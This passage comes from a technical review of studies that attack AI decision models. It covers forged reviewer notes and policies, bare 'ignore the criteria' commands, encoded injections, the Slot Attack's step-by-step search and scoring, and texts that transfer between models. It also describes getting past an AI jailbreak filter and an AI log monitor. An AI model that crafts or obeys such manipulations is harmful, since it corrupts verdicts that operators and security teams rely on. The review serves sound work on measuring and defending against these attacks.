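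| Hu and colleagues | twelve kinds of edit, three of them to the answer options | any, or one chosen beforehand, depending on the method | 64 to 1,024 per question and method | pairs of question and method that passed review | 46.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | up to four natural-sounding sentences, with new facts allowed | the most probable wrong answer | 64 per record | 508 records | 61.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | up to ten labelled comments without new facts | any | 100 per record | 216 records | 34.7% |

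Xu and colleagues always aim for the wrong answer that the model already considers most likely, while Birur and colleagues must also force the least likely ones, so Xu and colleagues do not necessarily have the best attack. In the invented example, one target per record could give anything from 2/8 to 5/8, depending on whether the attacker could force the chosen answer.

The tasks also differ. Birur and colleagues used complaints, code and contracts, while much of Xu and colleagues' material is exam questions and reasoning puzzles. Within *JevOut* alone, success on Jev ranged from 40.0% for legal reasoning to 85.7% for choosing a software tool, a wider spread than between the four overall rates. Results were similar when the conditions matched. Wang and colleagues ran the published JevOut code on a set of reasoning problems that Xu and colleagues had also used, and got 59.7%, compared with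 62.3% in the original study.

"Accuracy under attack" can refer to different measures. Birur and colleagues report 35.0% for Jev 1.13, while Hu and colleagues report 53.8% for the same version. Birur and colleagues count a record as lost if any attack on it succeeds. Hu and colleagues average over the individual altered questions, so a question that withstands eleven kinds of edit and fails against the twelfth still counts mostly in the model's favour. In their study, at least one method changed the verdict on 91.5% of the questions Jev had answered correctly, so its accuracy there is also far lower by the stricter standard.

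Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two general conditions for comparing attack rates: the rates must measure comparable things, and they must measure them accurately. Their examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests. In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method had 392 chances per request, and the older one had a single chance. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is

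$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, that is 98%, so the success rate can be very high even when each attempt has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

Attacks on verdicts don't follow this formula exactly, because decision models usually give the same answer to the same text. When Hu and colleagues repeated calls to Jev with unchanged questions, only 0.17% gave a wrong answer. But an attacker can still benefit from trying more texts. In *JevOut*, a single sentence written with the target in mind succeeded on 16.9% of records, while the full search succeeded on 61.4%.

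The accuracy condition concerns the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% can have different measured rates. If the judge has $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on the first, the measured rate is 60%. If it has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks clearly safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

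When an attack targets a verdict, software can compare the new answer with the reference label without a language-model judge. But a judge's errors can still affect the results when a language model decides whether the added text contains a new fact or changes the right answer. Wang and colleagues tested their check on 30 labelled comments. It caught all 20 that broke the rules but also rejected 3 of the 10 that didn't. A checker that is stricter with one style of writing than another would distort a comparison between attacks that use those styles.

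Comparisons within a single study are safer because the researchers can keep the records, permitted text and budget the same, but the set of initially correct records still varies by model. Birur and colleagues report 99.4% targeted success against GLiNER2.5, a small classifier, and 31.6% against Jev 1.14. Before the attack, GLiNER2.5 classified only 156 of the 240 records correctly, while Jev classified 238 correctly. This difference can't explain the whole gap, since the attack produced at least one wrong answer on every record GLiNER2.5 had initially classified correctly, but on only about 60% of Jev's. For smaller gaps, a fair comparison needs records that both models classified correctly before the attack.

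## Commands and forged prior decisions

Someone who wants a model to dismiss a leaked key can add a line to the code that orders the model to answer "placeholder or test". Or they can add a line stating that a security reviewer has already examined the finding and closed it as a test value. The second line is a forged prior decision, which is inserted text claiming that a reviewer, a policy or a system has already settled the case.

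Developers train models to refuse commands that appear inside the data. A forged decision claims that a reviewer has already closed the finding, and a model that sees only the record can't check whether that is true. In experiments so far, most models resisted bare commands but gave way to forged decisions much more often.

A bare command has also failed outside the laboratory. In 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing a message for AI analysers. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes it as apparently the first documented malware written to manipulate the AI that examines it. According to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*, the message instructed the model to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's system flagged the file anyway. This was one attempt against one vendor's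 product, so the result needs support from larger tests.

### Nine fixed texts against seven models

Birur and colleagues ran such a test before they began searching for text fitted to each record. They wrote three kinds of text:

- The bare command instructs the model to ignore the question's criteria and give the attacker's answer a probability of 1.
- The forged review note claims that somebody has already approved the attacker's answer, and instructs the model to treat the note as authoritative and return that answer.
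- The forged system result imitates the data that a decision model returns, with the attacker's answer at a probability of 1, and instructs the model to reuse this result without assessing the record again.

They wrote each kind in plain text and in two encodings, which made nine texts. They tried all nine on each of the 990 pairs of a record and a wrong answer, with one query per text. The rates include only initially correct records.

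Across about 950 pairs on GPT-6 Luna, reached through the Decisions API, the plain command produced the attacker's answer in 1.2% of attempts and the forged review note did so in 68.2%. The difference was smaller on Jev 1.13, where the note succeeded 16.7 percentage points more often than the command. The command worked at most 2.1% of the time on either version of Jev, so the note succeeded in fewer than one in five attempts on version 1.13. An operator who tested any of these models only with commands would conclude that it was almost immune to manipulation.

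GLiNER2.5, which has a different design from the other six models, is an exception. A single bare instruction is enough to change its answer. Resistance to commands therefore depends on the model, and an operator can't assume it.

The next table gives the results for all nine texts together. Clef is Cloudflare's decision model, and decider-4b and strands-2B are small models that anyone can download.

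| Model | Average success of one text | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy after all the fixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 6.3% | 99.2% | 55.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 52.5% |
| strands-2B | 8.8% | 90.4% | 39.2% |
| decider-4b | 9.9% | 90.8% | 35.0% |
| clef | 16.1% | 95.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.9% | 95.0% | 6.7% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 33.1% | 65.0% | 0.8% |

The averages look modest because they include encoded texts and bare commands, most of which failed on most models. The last column, accuracy under attack, is a much harsher measure because the model had to withstand every attempt on a record. A record with eight wrong answers faced 72 attempts. GPT-6 Luna withstood every attempt on 16 of the 240 records.

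An attacker who uses fixed texts needs to know the possible answers, but doesn't need to see the model's probabilities or send it trial queries. Each text named the desired answer, and the command and the review note also gave its definition. The forged system result included the question's internal identifier and followed the format of the model's own output. A vendor's public documentation describes the format, but not the names an operator gives the answers.

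### How much the forged decision adds

All three kinds of text contain a command, so the test compares a command alone with a command backed by a forged record. Birur and colleagues say the instructions in the bare command and the review note are identical, and attribute the whole 67-point rise on GPT-6 Luna to the fabricated decision. The two instructions ask for the same result, but in different words. The bare command tells the model to ignore the question's criteria, which is close to the stock phrases that developers train models to reject. The review note contains nothing so blatant, and some of the rise may come from that difference. The test also used only one basic wording of each kind, so other wordings could have given a larger or smaller gap.

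Their later search is a partial check, because it could leave the command out. It assembled texts from up to four components (a fake end to the document, a claim of authority, a statement of the answer, and a command) and dropped any that a text didn't need. Of the texts that succeeded, 57% had no command component on Jev 1.14, 56% on Jev 1.13 and 48% on GPT-6 Luna.

Birur and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the successful attacks on these models contain "no instruction of any kind". This slightly overstates the result, because they counted components, and a component that isn't labelled as an instruction can still work like one. In an example they print for the leaked key, the claim of authority includes a threat to penalise any classification that differs from the reviewer's, which puts much the same pressure on the model as an order. Even so, a defence that removed every explicit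 command would have left about half of these texts unchanged.

### Why a claim might work where an order fails

Birur and colleagues suggest that forged decisions influence models because the models' job includes considering the real earlier decisions that records often contain. For example, a secret scanner's finding may come with a note from an engineer who reviewed it last month, and a model that ignored the note would do its job badly. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose orders count and puts text inside the data last. A statement that an engineer closed the finding isn't an order, so a model can follow the hierarchy perfectly and still treat the statement as true. Birur and colleagues say their data support this explanation but don't establish it.

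The explanation doesn't account for the forged note's location, which is always the outsider's own field. A bank employee who found the bank's internal review at the bottom of a customer's letter would wonder how it got there. The models may therefore be failing to track who wrote which part of the record, as well as accepting claims about earlier decisions. The fake end to the document may exploit this failure by making the text after it look like someone else's.

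One way to separate the two is to place the same forged note in the customer's field and then in a field reserved for reviewers. A model that tracked authorship would change its verdict only in the second case. The published test can't separate them because the note appeared only in the attacker's field.

### What reasoning changes

Some of the better evidence for the explanation comes from GPT-6 Luna's ordinary chat interface, where a developer can set how much the model reasons before it answers. Birur and colleagues repeated their search there with no, low and high reasoning effort. The success rate fell from 76.5% with no reasoning to 59.9% at high effort.

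The successful texts also changed. A command component appeared in 32% of them without reasoning and in 17% at either level of reasoning. Combining these shares with the success rates gives approximate counts:

| Successful texts on the chat interface | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| With a command component | about 230 | about 100 |
| Without a command component | about 490 | about 485 |

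Nearly all of the improvement came from texts that included a command. Attacks without one succeeded about as often as before. The search stops at the first text that works, so the counts partly reflect the order in which it tried the texts, but the difference between the two groups is large.

In the test with fixed texts, reasoning even raised the success rate of one forgery, the plain forged system result, from 36.1% to 44.8% of attempts. Presumably a model that reasons about a record can use a false result as a premise, but Birur and colleagues didn't examine what the model wrote while reasoning.

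They also write that reasoning suppresses attacks driven by commands "almost entirely". This fits the texts that consisted only of a command, whose successes fell from 105 to 17, but not the hundred or so successes at high effort in which a command was still part of the text. These results all come from one model, so they don't show that reasoning would have the same effect on another.

### Encoded text

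Attackers sometimes disguise text to get it past a filter for suspicious words. Birur and colleagues tried two disguises. The first was Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that any programmer can decode. They gave the models no hint that the text needed decoding. The second put an invisible character, the zero-width space, between every two letters.

Disguising the text with Base64 or invisible characters mostly weakened the attack. Base64 text worked in only 0.6% to 8.8% of attempts, depending on the model, and did worse than plain text on all seven models. Text with invisible characters did worse than plain text on six models and equally well on Jev 1.14. Birur and colleagues reason that the attack depends on the model understanding the text, so a disguise makes it less effective and has no benefit when there is no filter to evade.

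This test had no filter in front of the model, though an operator may well use one. The results suggest that base64 would be of little use against a filter, because an encoded text that got past it would rarely change the verdict. Invisible characters could be more useful, at least on Jev 1.14, where they did not make the attack less effective.

### Forged authority in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar pattern with a different task and an older model. Companies log the traffic that reaches their servers, and some use a language model to sort malicious entries from harmless ones. An intruder writes part of each log entry about their own requests, because the log records the web address they requested, the user name they tried and the name their browser gave. The study tested what happens when the intruder uses these fields to address the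 model.

Pandey, of the cloud company DigitalOcean, and Bhujang, of Arizona State University, tested a single model, GPT-4o mini, on logs that a program had generated from templates of common attacks. Each combination of attack, defence and task had 200 entries, 120 of them malicious. They added text to one field of each malicious entry and counted how often the model then labelled the entry benign.

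The researchers compared four set-ups. The naive prompt gave the model a brief role and the raw log. Structured prompting marked each field with tags and told the model the contents were untrusted data. Sanitising added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. Constrained output used structured prompting without the filter and forced the model's answer into a fixed form.

| Added text | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
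|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Fake end of the log with a forged result | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Command labelled as base64 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the false claim of authority, a supposed administrator or security lead had cleared the entry. This claim hid 82 of the 120 attacks under the naive prompt. The example that Pandey and Bhujang print also includes an order to mark the entry as benign, so this again compares a command alone with a command backed by a forged decision. The text labelled as base64 was an ordinary, unencoded command with a misleading prefix, so its failure is better evidence about commands than about encoding.

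Structured prompting clearly helped against the claim of authority, but the differences between the three defences are harder to interpret. Pandey and Bhujang give a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points for the main rates, so sanitising may have been no worse than structured prompting alone. The true margins are probably wider, because the 120 entries were generated from the same few templates and aren't independent.

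The rise from 15% to 33% under constrained output is too large to dismiss in this way. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model defers more to the forged authority when it has only two answers to choose from. But they list three permitted labels (benign, suspicious and malicious) and say they applied the constraint after the model had answered. A constraint applied then can't have changed how the model read the log. Converting the replies into fixed labels may have produced some of the extra benign verdicts, but this can't be checked without the original replies.

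Direct commands sometimes worked on other tasks. They succeeded in up to 15% of cases when the model had to summarise an entry, depending on the defence, and in up to 9% when it had to recommend a response. Faking the end of the log was by far the strongest attack on summaries, with 96% success under the naive prompt and 38% under constrained output. The measure for summaries is looser, since a summary counted as a success for the attacker if it left out the attack or contradicted the evidence with a benign conclusion.

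Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator that contained no language model and based its behaviour on earlier published findings about prompt injection. It predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of the malicious entries under the naive prompt, but they hid none from GPT-4o mini. The gap shows the risk of judging a model by results from its predecessors. It is also consistent with the idea that developers have trained models to resist the best-known phrases. If so, models would not have had the same training against attacks that have received less attention.

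### Forged policies and forged histories

An attacker can also forge a policy instead of a decision. The policy might state that the company treats every key in a certain folder as test data, without claiming that anybody has looked at the leaked key. The model is left to infer that the leaked key is test data too. The attacker could reuse the same text for many records, whereas a forged review normally refers to a particular case.

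In *Jev as a judge*, a study for the software vendor Datadog, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) evaluated Jev as a detector of prompt injection and showed that counterfeit classification policies can steer its decisions. They also used such policies to get past a check in LangChain, a framework for building agents. The check uses Jev's verdict on the risk of a tool call to help decide whether the agent may make the call.

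Forged history has worked against a chatbot too. Google Cloud describes a test by the offensive security team at Mandiant, its security subsidiary. The chatbot system sent the conversation record back to the server in a form that users could edit, and the team inserted fake system messages into it. The model accepted them as fact, disregarded its main instructions and let the team make unauthorised changes to accounts. Mandiant's testers could write in the part of the input reserved for the system, which a complainant cannot do. Text at the end of a complaint has to pass for somebody else's message even though it is in the complainant's own field. On GPT-6 Luna, the forged review note worked in about two attempts out of three.

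## Automated search for effective text, and its cost

Most single attempts to change a verdict fail, but an attacker who can query the model again can discard the texts that fail and improve the ones that nearly work. Hu and colleagues measured the difference on 465 pairs of a question and a kind of edit. They used a generator, which is a program, usually a language model, that writes candidate texts. Its first text flipped Jev's verdict in 13.1% of cases. Searches that ended within 24 queries flipped it in 29.0%, and the full search flipped it in 43.2%.

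More queries help in two ways. For most kinds of edit, the generator writes its first 24 texts without feedback, so the early gain comes from having more texts to choose from. After that, the generator also receives data on how far each text moved the verdict and can build on the best ones.

### Earlier searches against model judges

Automated search of this kind is older than decision models. Researchers often have one language model grade the answers of another, and these judges were early targets. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, includes two attacks from 2024. Raina, Liusie and Gales studied universal texts, which raise a judge's score for any answer they are added to. JudgeDeceiver, by Shi and colleagues, optimises an injected text so that a judge comparing several answers picks the attacker's.

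Later researchers extended both ideas. *Style Over Substance* (2026) describes wrappers that leave the content unchanged but flip the verdicts of models that judge safety. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested an adaptive search against model judges and found that 50.5% to 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another.

One well-known search method uses a model's weights to calculate which change of wording would help an attacker most. Companies that sell hosted models such as Jev don't release the weights, so the attacker has to learn from the model's answers alone.

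### How the Slot Attack builds a text

Birur and colleagues call their search the Slot Attack, after the four slots it fills: a fake end to the document, a claim of authority, a statement of the answer, and a command. A generator model reads the record and writes four candidates for each slot. The claim of authority can therefore cite a contract reviewer below a clause and a software maintainer below a bug report. Any slot can also stay empty, which gives $5^4 = 625$ possible combinations at the start. The search tries only a small part of them:

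1. It sends the unaltered record to get the model's normal answer and probabilities.
2. It tries each of the 16 candidates alone and keeps the five best. It then adds a second component to those five, again keeps the five best results, and continues in this way.
3. If the best text scores high enough, the search sends it again in a fresh call. Only a second answer in the attacker's favour counts as a success.
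4. If there is no success, the search swaps the wording of one component at a time, keeps the swaps that help, and drops any component that the text can do without.
5. It removes each remaining component in turn to see how far the score falls. The generator then writes stronger versions of the components that mattered and tries a different approach for those that didn't.

Steps 4 and 5 can repeat for up to five rounds, with another check for success in each round. The search ends early if the score stops improving.

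Because the search removes unnecessary components, the texts that succeed also show what each model is susceptible to. On GLiNER2.5, 98% of the successful texts had a single component, compared with 23% on clef. The two versions of Jev required the most elaborate texts.

### The score behind each choice

To compare two texts that have both failed, the search needs to know which came closer. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

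$$\text{margin} = \ln\frac{\max(p_t,\ 0.005)}{\max(p_r,\ 0.005)}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target, the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and $p_r$ is the probability of its strongest rival. The margin is positive when the target is more likely than the rival, zero when they are equally likely, and negative otherwise. The floor of 0.005 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

The following invented figures show how the search would rank three texts added to the leaked key:

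| Added text | Real credential | Placeholder or test (target) | Third answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Text B already produces the wrong verdict, but the search requires a margin above 0.20, meaning the target must be about 22% more probable than its rival. This guards against near ties, where the verdict could change on the next call. Text C meets the requirement, so the search tests it with the fresh call.

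Jev and GPT-6 Luna round probabilities to two decimal places, so a target shown as 0.00 could have a probability of 0.004 or one in a million. An attacker can't see changes that small in the target's probability, but can still see the probabilities of the other answers. While the target is below 0.01, the search therefore uses a different score, which rises when a text lowers the leading answer's probability and when it spreads probability more evenly across the menu of answers.

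Suppose a text lowers "real credential" from 0.93 to 0.71 and raises the third answer from 0.07 to 0.29, while the target stays at 0.00. The verdict hasn't changed, but the correct answer is now less probable, so the search keeps the text and builds on it. When the target reaches 0.01, the search switches to scoring texts by the margin. It subtracts 20 from every early score so that a text that raises the target to at least 0.01 always ranks above one that doesn't.

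Birur and colleagues argue that an attacker who used only the margin would see the same value for every text while the target was at 0.00. Their formula doesn't quite support this. In the example, the margin rises from −5.23 to −4.96 because the rival weakens, so the margin alone would also have favoured the text. The extra score may therefore help less than they suggest.

Neither score helps with a yes/no question when the target answer's probability is reported as 0.00, because the other answer stays at 1.00 until the target's probability is large enough to round to 0.01. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that defenders can hinder attacks that rely on probabilities by truncating them or adding noise. Rounding to two decimals hinders attacks on yes/no questions in the same way, but an attacker can often work around it when there are more possible answers.

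### Results for seven models

Birur and colleagues took 15 records from each of 16 tasks in Decision Bench, 240 in all. For every model, they ran a new search for each of the 990 pairs of a record and a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | Targeted success | Full control | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
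| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 10.8% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |

An operator can't judge a model's resistance to attack from its ordinary accuracy. Clef and GPT-6 Luna classify almost the same share of records correctly, yet the attack succeeds 19 percentage points more often on GPT-6 Luna. The attack's success rate differs by 22 points between strands-2B and decider-4b, which are also nearly equal in accuracy.

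The search succeeded three to eight times as often as the average fixed text, depending on the model. That comparison overstates the search's advantage, because an attacker with nine fixed texts can try all nine. On GPT-6 Luna, the fixed texts together had already cut accuracy from 95.0% to 6.7%, so the search could reduce it little further. The search made much more difference on strands-2B, where accuracy was 39.2% after the fixed texts and 10.8% after the search.

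### What a success costs

A successful search took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost between $0.0020 and $0.0201. The campaign against all seven models cost $32.27, which is about half a cent per record-target pair and less than a cent per success, including the cost of failed searches. These figures cover the generator and the queries, but not the computers Birur and colleagues used to host three of the models.

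These prices will rarely stop an attacker who has access to the model. A limit on the number of queries may not help much either, since sixty queries spread over a day can look like ordinary use. The prices don't include the work of finding out the operator's question and menu, which may be the harder part.

Birur and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the longest search. They state that no search reached the limit of 256 queries and that the longest took 251, but an appendix gives the highest count across all runs as 261. This discrepancy hardly affects the medians, but it leaves some doubt about whether every failed search had stopped making progress or whether a few ran out of queries.

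### Whether the attacker needs the probabilities

The Slot Attack differs from the fixed texts in three ways: it fits the text to the record, makes more queries and uses the model's probabilities. Birur and colleagues didn't test a version that uses only the model's answers, so their results can't show how much each difference contributes. This matters because complainants don't normally see the probabilities.

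They offer indirect evidence that the probabilities help. On every model except GLiNER2.5, between 52% and 79% of the successes took more than 18 queries, so they needed more than the opening round. Continued searching was therefore useful, but a search without probabilities might also have gained from more queries.

The second piece of evidence comes from pairs in which the target answer started with a probability below 0.01 and another answer had at least 0.99, so the probabilities gave the search almost no guidance at first. On Jev 1.13, the search succeeded on 26% of these pairs and 62% of the others. The rates were 11% and 60% on strands-2B, and 47% and 70% on clef. But the model was also most certain on these records, so they might be harder to attack with any method. On GPT-6 Luna, the rates were almost the same, at 88% and 89%.

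One result suggests that an attacker doesn't always need the model to report probabilities. GPT-6 Luna's chat interface returned only a letter, so Birur and colleagues sent each text nine times and estimated the probability of each answer from how often it came back. The search still succeeded on 76.5% of pairs. However, this method requires a model whose answers vary between identical calls, and Jev's answers rarely vary.

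Researchers who attack image classifiers have studied the label-only case for longer. *GuidedRay* (2026), for example, describes an attack that aims for a chosen wrong label when the attacker sees only the top label and has at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts, which is much harder with a sentence, so success with images is only weak evidence about documents.

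### Why some decisions yield more easily

The search's success rate varied widely with what the model had to decide. The search succeeded on only 3% to 9% of pairs when Jev had to decide which team should handle a complaint, what the complaint was about, or what type of clause a contract contained. Across all seven models, the success rate was 83% to 100% when they had to identify the file that a bug fix had changed, and 73% to 100% when they had to decide from release notes whether a new software version was a major, minor or patch release.

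Birur and colleagues explain this by how far the record itself determines the answer. A complaint about a mortgage still describes a mortgage after someone adds a sentence calling it a student loan, so the addition contradicts the rest of the record. A bug report may fit several files, so an added sentence can name one of them without contradicting the rest of the report. The explanation is plausible, but each task had only 15 records, and nobody has yet varied how far a record determines the answer while keeping everything else the same.

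In the easy cases, it is also least clear that the model made a mistake. A maintainer's statement of which file the fix changed would be good evidence. A model that accepts the same statement from an outsider has relied on the wrong person, but it hasn't ignored anything in the record.

Given this pattern, operators can infer little about any one task from an average over 16 tasks. Birur and colleagues warn of harms that include misrouted complaints, yet misrouting a complaint was one of the hardest results to force on Jev.

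### Twelve kinds of edit

The Slot Attack only adds text at the end of a field. Hu and colleagues compared a wider range of edits on Jev 1.13 in their benchmark, JevAdvBench. The last three rows of the table show edits to the answer options, and all the rates include only edits that passed the review.

| Edit | Success | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Changing characters within words | 24.1% | 578 |
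| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Rephrasing a sentence | 8.0% | 18 |
| Adding background that doesn't bear on the question | 67.4% | 24 |
| Adding someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% | 24 |
| Adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 24 |
| Adding a command to replace the task | 92.0% | 24 |
| Adding a notice from a fake administrator | 86.1% | 24 |
| Reordering the evidence | 72.0% | 107 |
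| Attaching a command to a wrong option | 21.1% | 20 |
| Reordering the options | 2.4% | 24 |
| Adding options that are nearly right | 8.3% | 8 |

Changes that keep the wording close to the original have little effect, and the character edits that do work take hundreds of queries. Text that points towards a wrong answer is far more effective. The figure for reordering the evidence is based on only 25 questions, with a confidence interval from 33% to 100%. The median of 24 queries recurs because the search sends queries in batches of 24 and checks whether to stop only after each batch. An attacker who stopped at the first success would often need fewer.

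"Command" means different things in different studies, so the 92.0% for commands does not necessarily contradict the results for fixed texts, among which a bare command worked on Jev at most 2.1% of the time. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) likewise found that common prompt injections changed none of Jev's correct verdicts in 10,240 tests. Hu and colleagues let their generator write 30 to 180 words, which could include misleading claims and false announcements that the criteria had changed. Their printed example, which claims to clarify the task and says that the criteria have been updated, is closer to a forged policy than to a bare command.

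Search explains part of the remaining difference, because a single proposal from the three command-based methods worked only about a quarter of the time. That is still far more than 2.1%. An operator who reads that Jev resists commands should therefore check how varied the commands were and whether the attacker could revise them.

Hu and colleagues then tried the texts they had found against Jev on eight models that anyone can download, with no further search. The texts flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of these models' correct verdicts. Texts fitted to the eight models would probably flip more. It is unclear how much the search on Jev contributed to this success, because Hu and colleagues didn't try the generator's unrefined first proposals on the eight models, and some of those might have worked just as well.

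Hu and colleagues' benchmark texts also worked against a kind of system in real use. Agentgateway, an open-source program that passes requests to language models, can use Jev to block jailbreaks, rejecting any request that Jev rates 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 3. A well-known jailbreak prompt scored 2.5. With a flawed argument added, it scored below 1.9 in all three trials and went through. Hu and colleagues had found the argument while attacking a benchmark question, but they screened their texts on a copy of the gateway's check before trying them on the gateway itself.

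The ranking of models can also change with the kind of edit. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 model configurations on text and found that models that withstand rewording don't necessarily withstand prompt injection.

### Text that works on new records

Searching separately for each record is impractical for someone who gets one chance to file a complaint and can't test drafts. Two groups looked for ways to search beforehand.

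Liu and colleagues replaced the generator with simple word edits so that the search could run as fast as Jev responds. The program keeps the 16 best texts, makes 64 altered copies by adding, deleting or swapping words, tests them, and repeats. A search of 2,000 queries on an e-mail took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. The method flipped 58 of 180 confident and correct verdicts across nine public datasets, using texts of 5 to 29 tokens. Each of these searches started from a text that had already worked on e-mails, and most successes still took more than 1,000 queries, many more than the Slot Attack needs.

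They then looked for one text per dataset that would work on many documents. They tuned each text on ten documents and tested it on documents not used in the search. Together, the texts flipped 114 of 264 verdicts (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. The text that transferred best flipped 90% to 100% of the verdicts in five other datasets, each with a different question. The average over all 72 pairings of a text with a dataset it was not tuned on was 18%.

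All nine datasets consisted of yes/no questions, and the attacker always wanted to turn "yes" into "no". A text that makes Jev more likely to answer "no" to any question would work across all such tasks. The results therefore don't show that one text could get complaints routed to a chosen department, or turn "no" into "yes".

*S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from LEVER's, reuses methods instead of fixed wording. The system searches on 50 practice tasks and records which kinds of text worked on which kinds of decision. For a new record, a language model picks suitable methods and writes a single text, without sending any trial queries. On Jev 1.14, this produced a wrong verdict on 72.0% of tasks, averaged over four benchmarks. The rate includes tasks that Jev got wrong from the start, so it would be about 78% of the initially correct ones.

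The practice tasks account for much of this. On one benchmark, the success rate was 36.0% without them, 50.5% with five and 70.5% with all fifty. The practice tasks came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, so an attacker would need similar tasks to practise on. The lead over rival methods is also less certain than it appears, because the team's run of the JevOut method succeeded on 19% of tasks, whereas Xu and colleagues reported 61.4% on other tasks and an earlier version of Jev.

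Wang, Li and colleagues say their texts preserve the facts, but their methods include invented review notes, false security alerts and claims that someone has already completed the task. Many of these texts add a new fact under the definition used for LEVER. They are better evidence about forgeries and false claims than about argument alone.

A flipped verdict didn't always lead to harm. In a test of 150 agent tasks, the attack made Jev choose the wrong tool in 58.7% of cases, but only 24.0% ended in a forbidden action. The language model that had to fill in the details of the action often refused.

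### Two versions of Jev

TypeSafe's newer version of Jev resists the Slot Attack slightly better than the older one, but not uniformly. Birur and colleagues compared the two on the 981 record-target pairs on which both versions were initially correct.

| Result of the search | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Succeeded on both versions | 251 |
| Succeeded only on Jev 1.13 | 107 |
| Succeeded only on Jev 1.14 | 57 |
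| Failed on both versions | 566 |

Jev 1.14 therefore withstood 107 attacks that had worked on its predecessor and failed against 57 that hadn't. The new failures were concentrated in one task, assigning a company to an industry. Upgrading could have made an operator who used Jev for that task more vulnerable, even though Jev's resistance improved on average. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the generator writes new texts for every search, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a split as uneven as 107 to 57.

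The results of Wang, Li and colleagues also vary by task. Recalculated as a share of initially correct verdicts, their attack's success rate on one benchmark was about 76% with Jev 1.13 and 79% with Jev 1.14. On another, where the model judges whether an agent's actions are risky, the rate was about 85% with Jev 1.13 and 78% with Jev 1.14.

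## Plausible false evidence

Plausible false evidence consists of inserted claims that read naturally, support the wrong answer and are untrue or unverified. For example, someone who wants a model to dismiss the leaked key might add a code comment stating that the file belongs to a training course and that its keys never opened anything. The comment only gives the model information about the case, without giving an order or claiming that anybody has reviewed the finding.

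A false statement about the case is harder to spot than a command or a forged decision, because honest people write similar statements. A defender can look for commands, since an honest complaint has little reason to address a model, and a forged decision is out of place in a field that only outsiders write. But honest programmers also leave comments about training courses. The skills that applicants hid in their résumés were likewise unverified claims, and detectors found them only because the text was invisible.

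### When a model is wrong to believe a claim

A model that sees only the record can't call the course's organisers or try the key. Whether accepting the claim is a mistake depends partly on what would follow if it were true.

If the file really came from a course with dummy keys, "placeholder or test" would be the right answer. A model that switches to that answer has reasoned correctly from a false premise, and the fault lies in the system that passed on an outsider's statement without checking it. If the outsider writes only that the company trains new programmers, a model that changes its verdict has reasoned badly, because such a company can still have real keys in its code. A model also reasons badly if it accepts the claim about dummy keys when the code excerpt shows the key opening a live payment system.

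The writer's motives matter as well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how:

$$\frac{P(T \mid c)}{P(R \mid c)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(c \mid T)}{P(c \mid R)}$$

Here $T$ means that the key is a test value, $R$ that it is real, and $c$ that somebody has written the claim. The last fraction compares how likely the writer is to make the claim when the key is a test value with how likely they are to make it when the key is real. The following invented figures start from a 5% probability of a test value:

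| Writer | Makes the claim if the key is a test value | Makes the claim if the key is real | Probability of a test value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with nothing to gain | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| Average outsider | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Thief | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The sentence is the same in every row, but the operator is better placed than the model to know who can write in the field and what they would gain. The thief's claim changes nothing, which agrees with the game-theory argument that Wang and colleagues use against unverifiable claims. In the same theory, claims that a listener can verify remain informative, whoever makes them.

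### Natural-sounding additions

In *JevOut*, Xu and colleagues tried to isolate bad reasoning by adding text that may contain invented facts but should not change the right answer, even for a reader who believes all of it.
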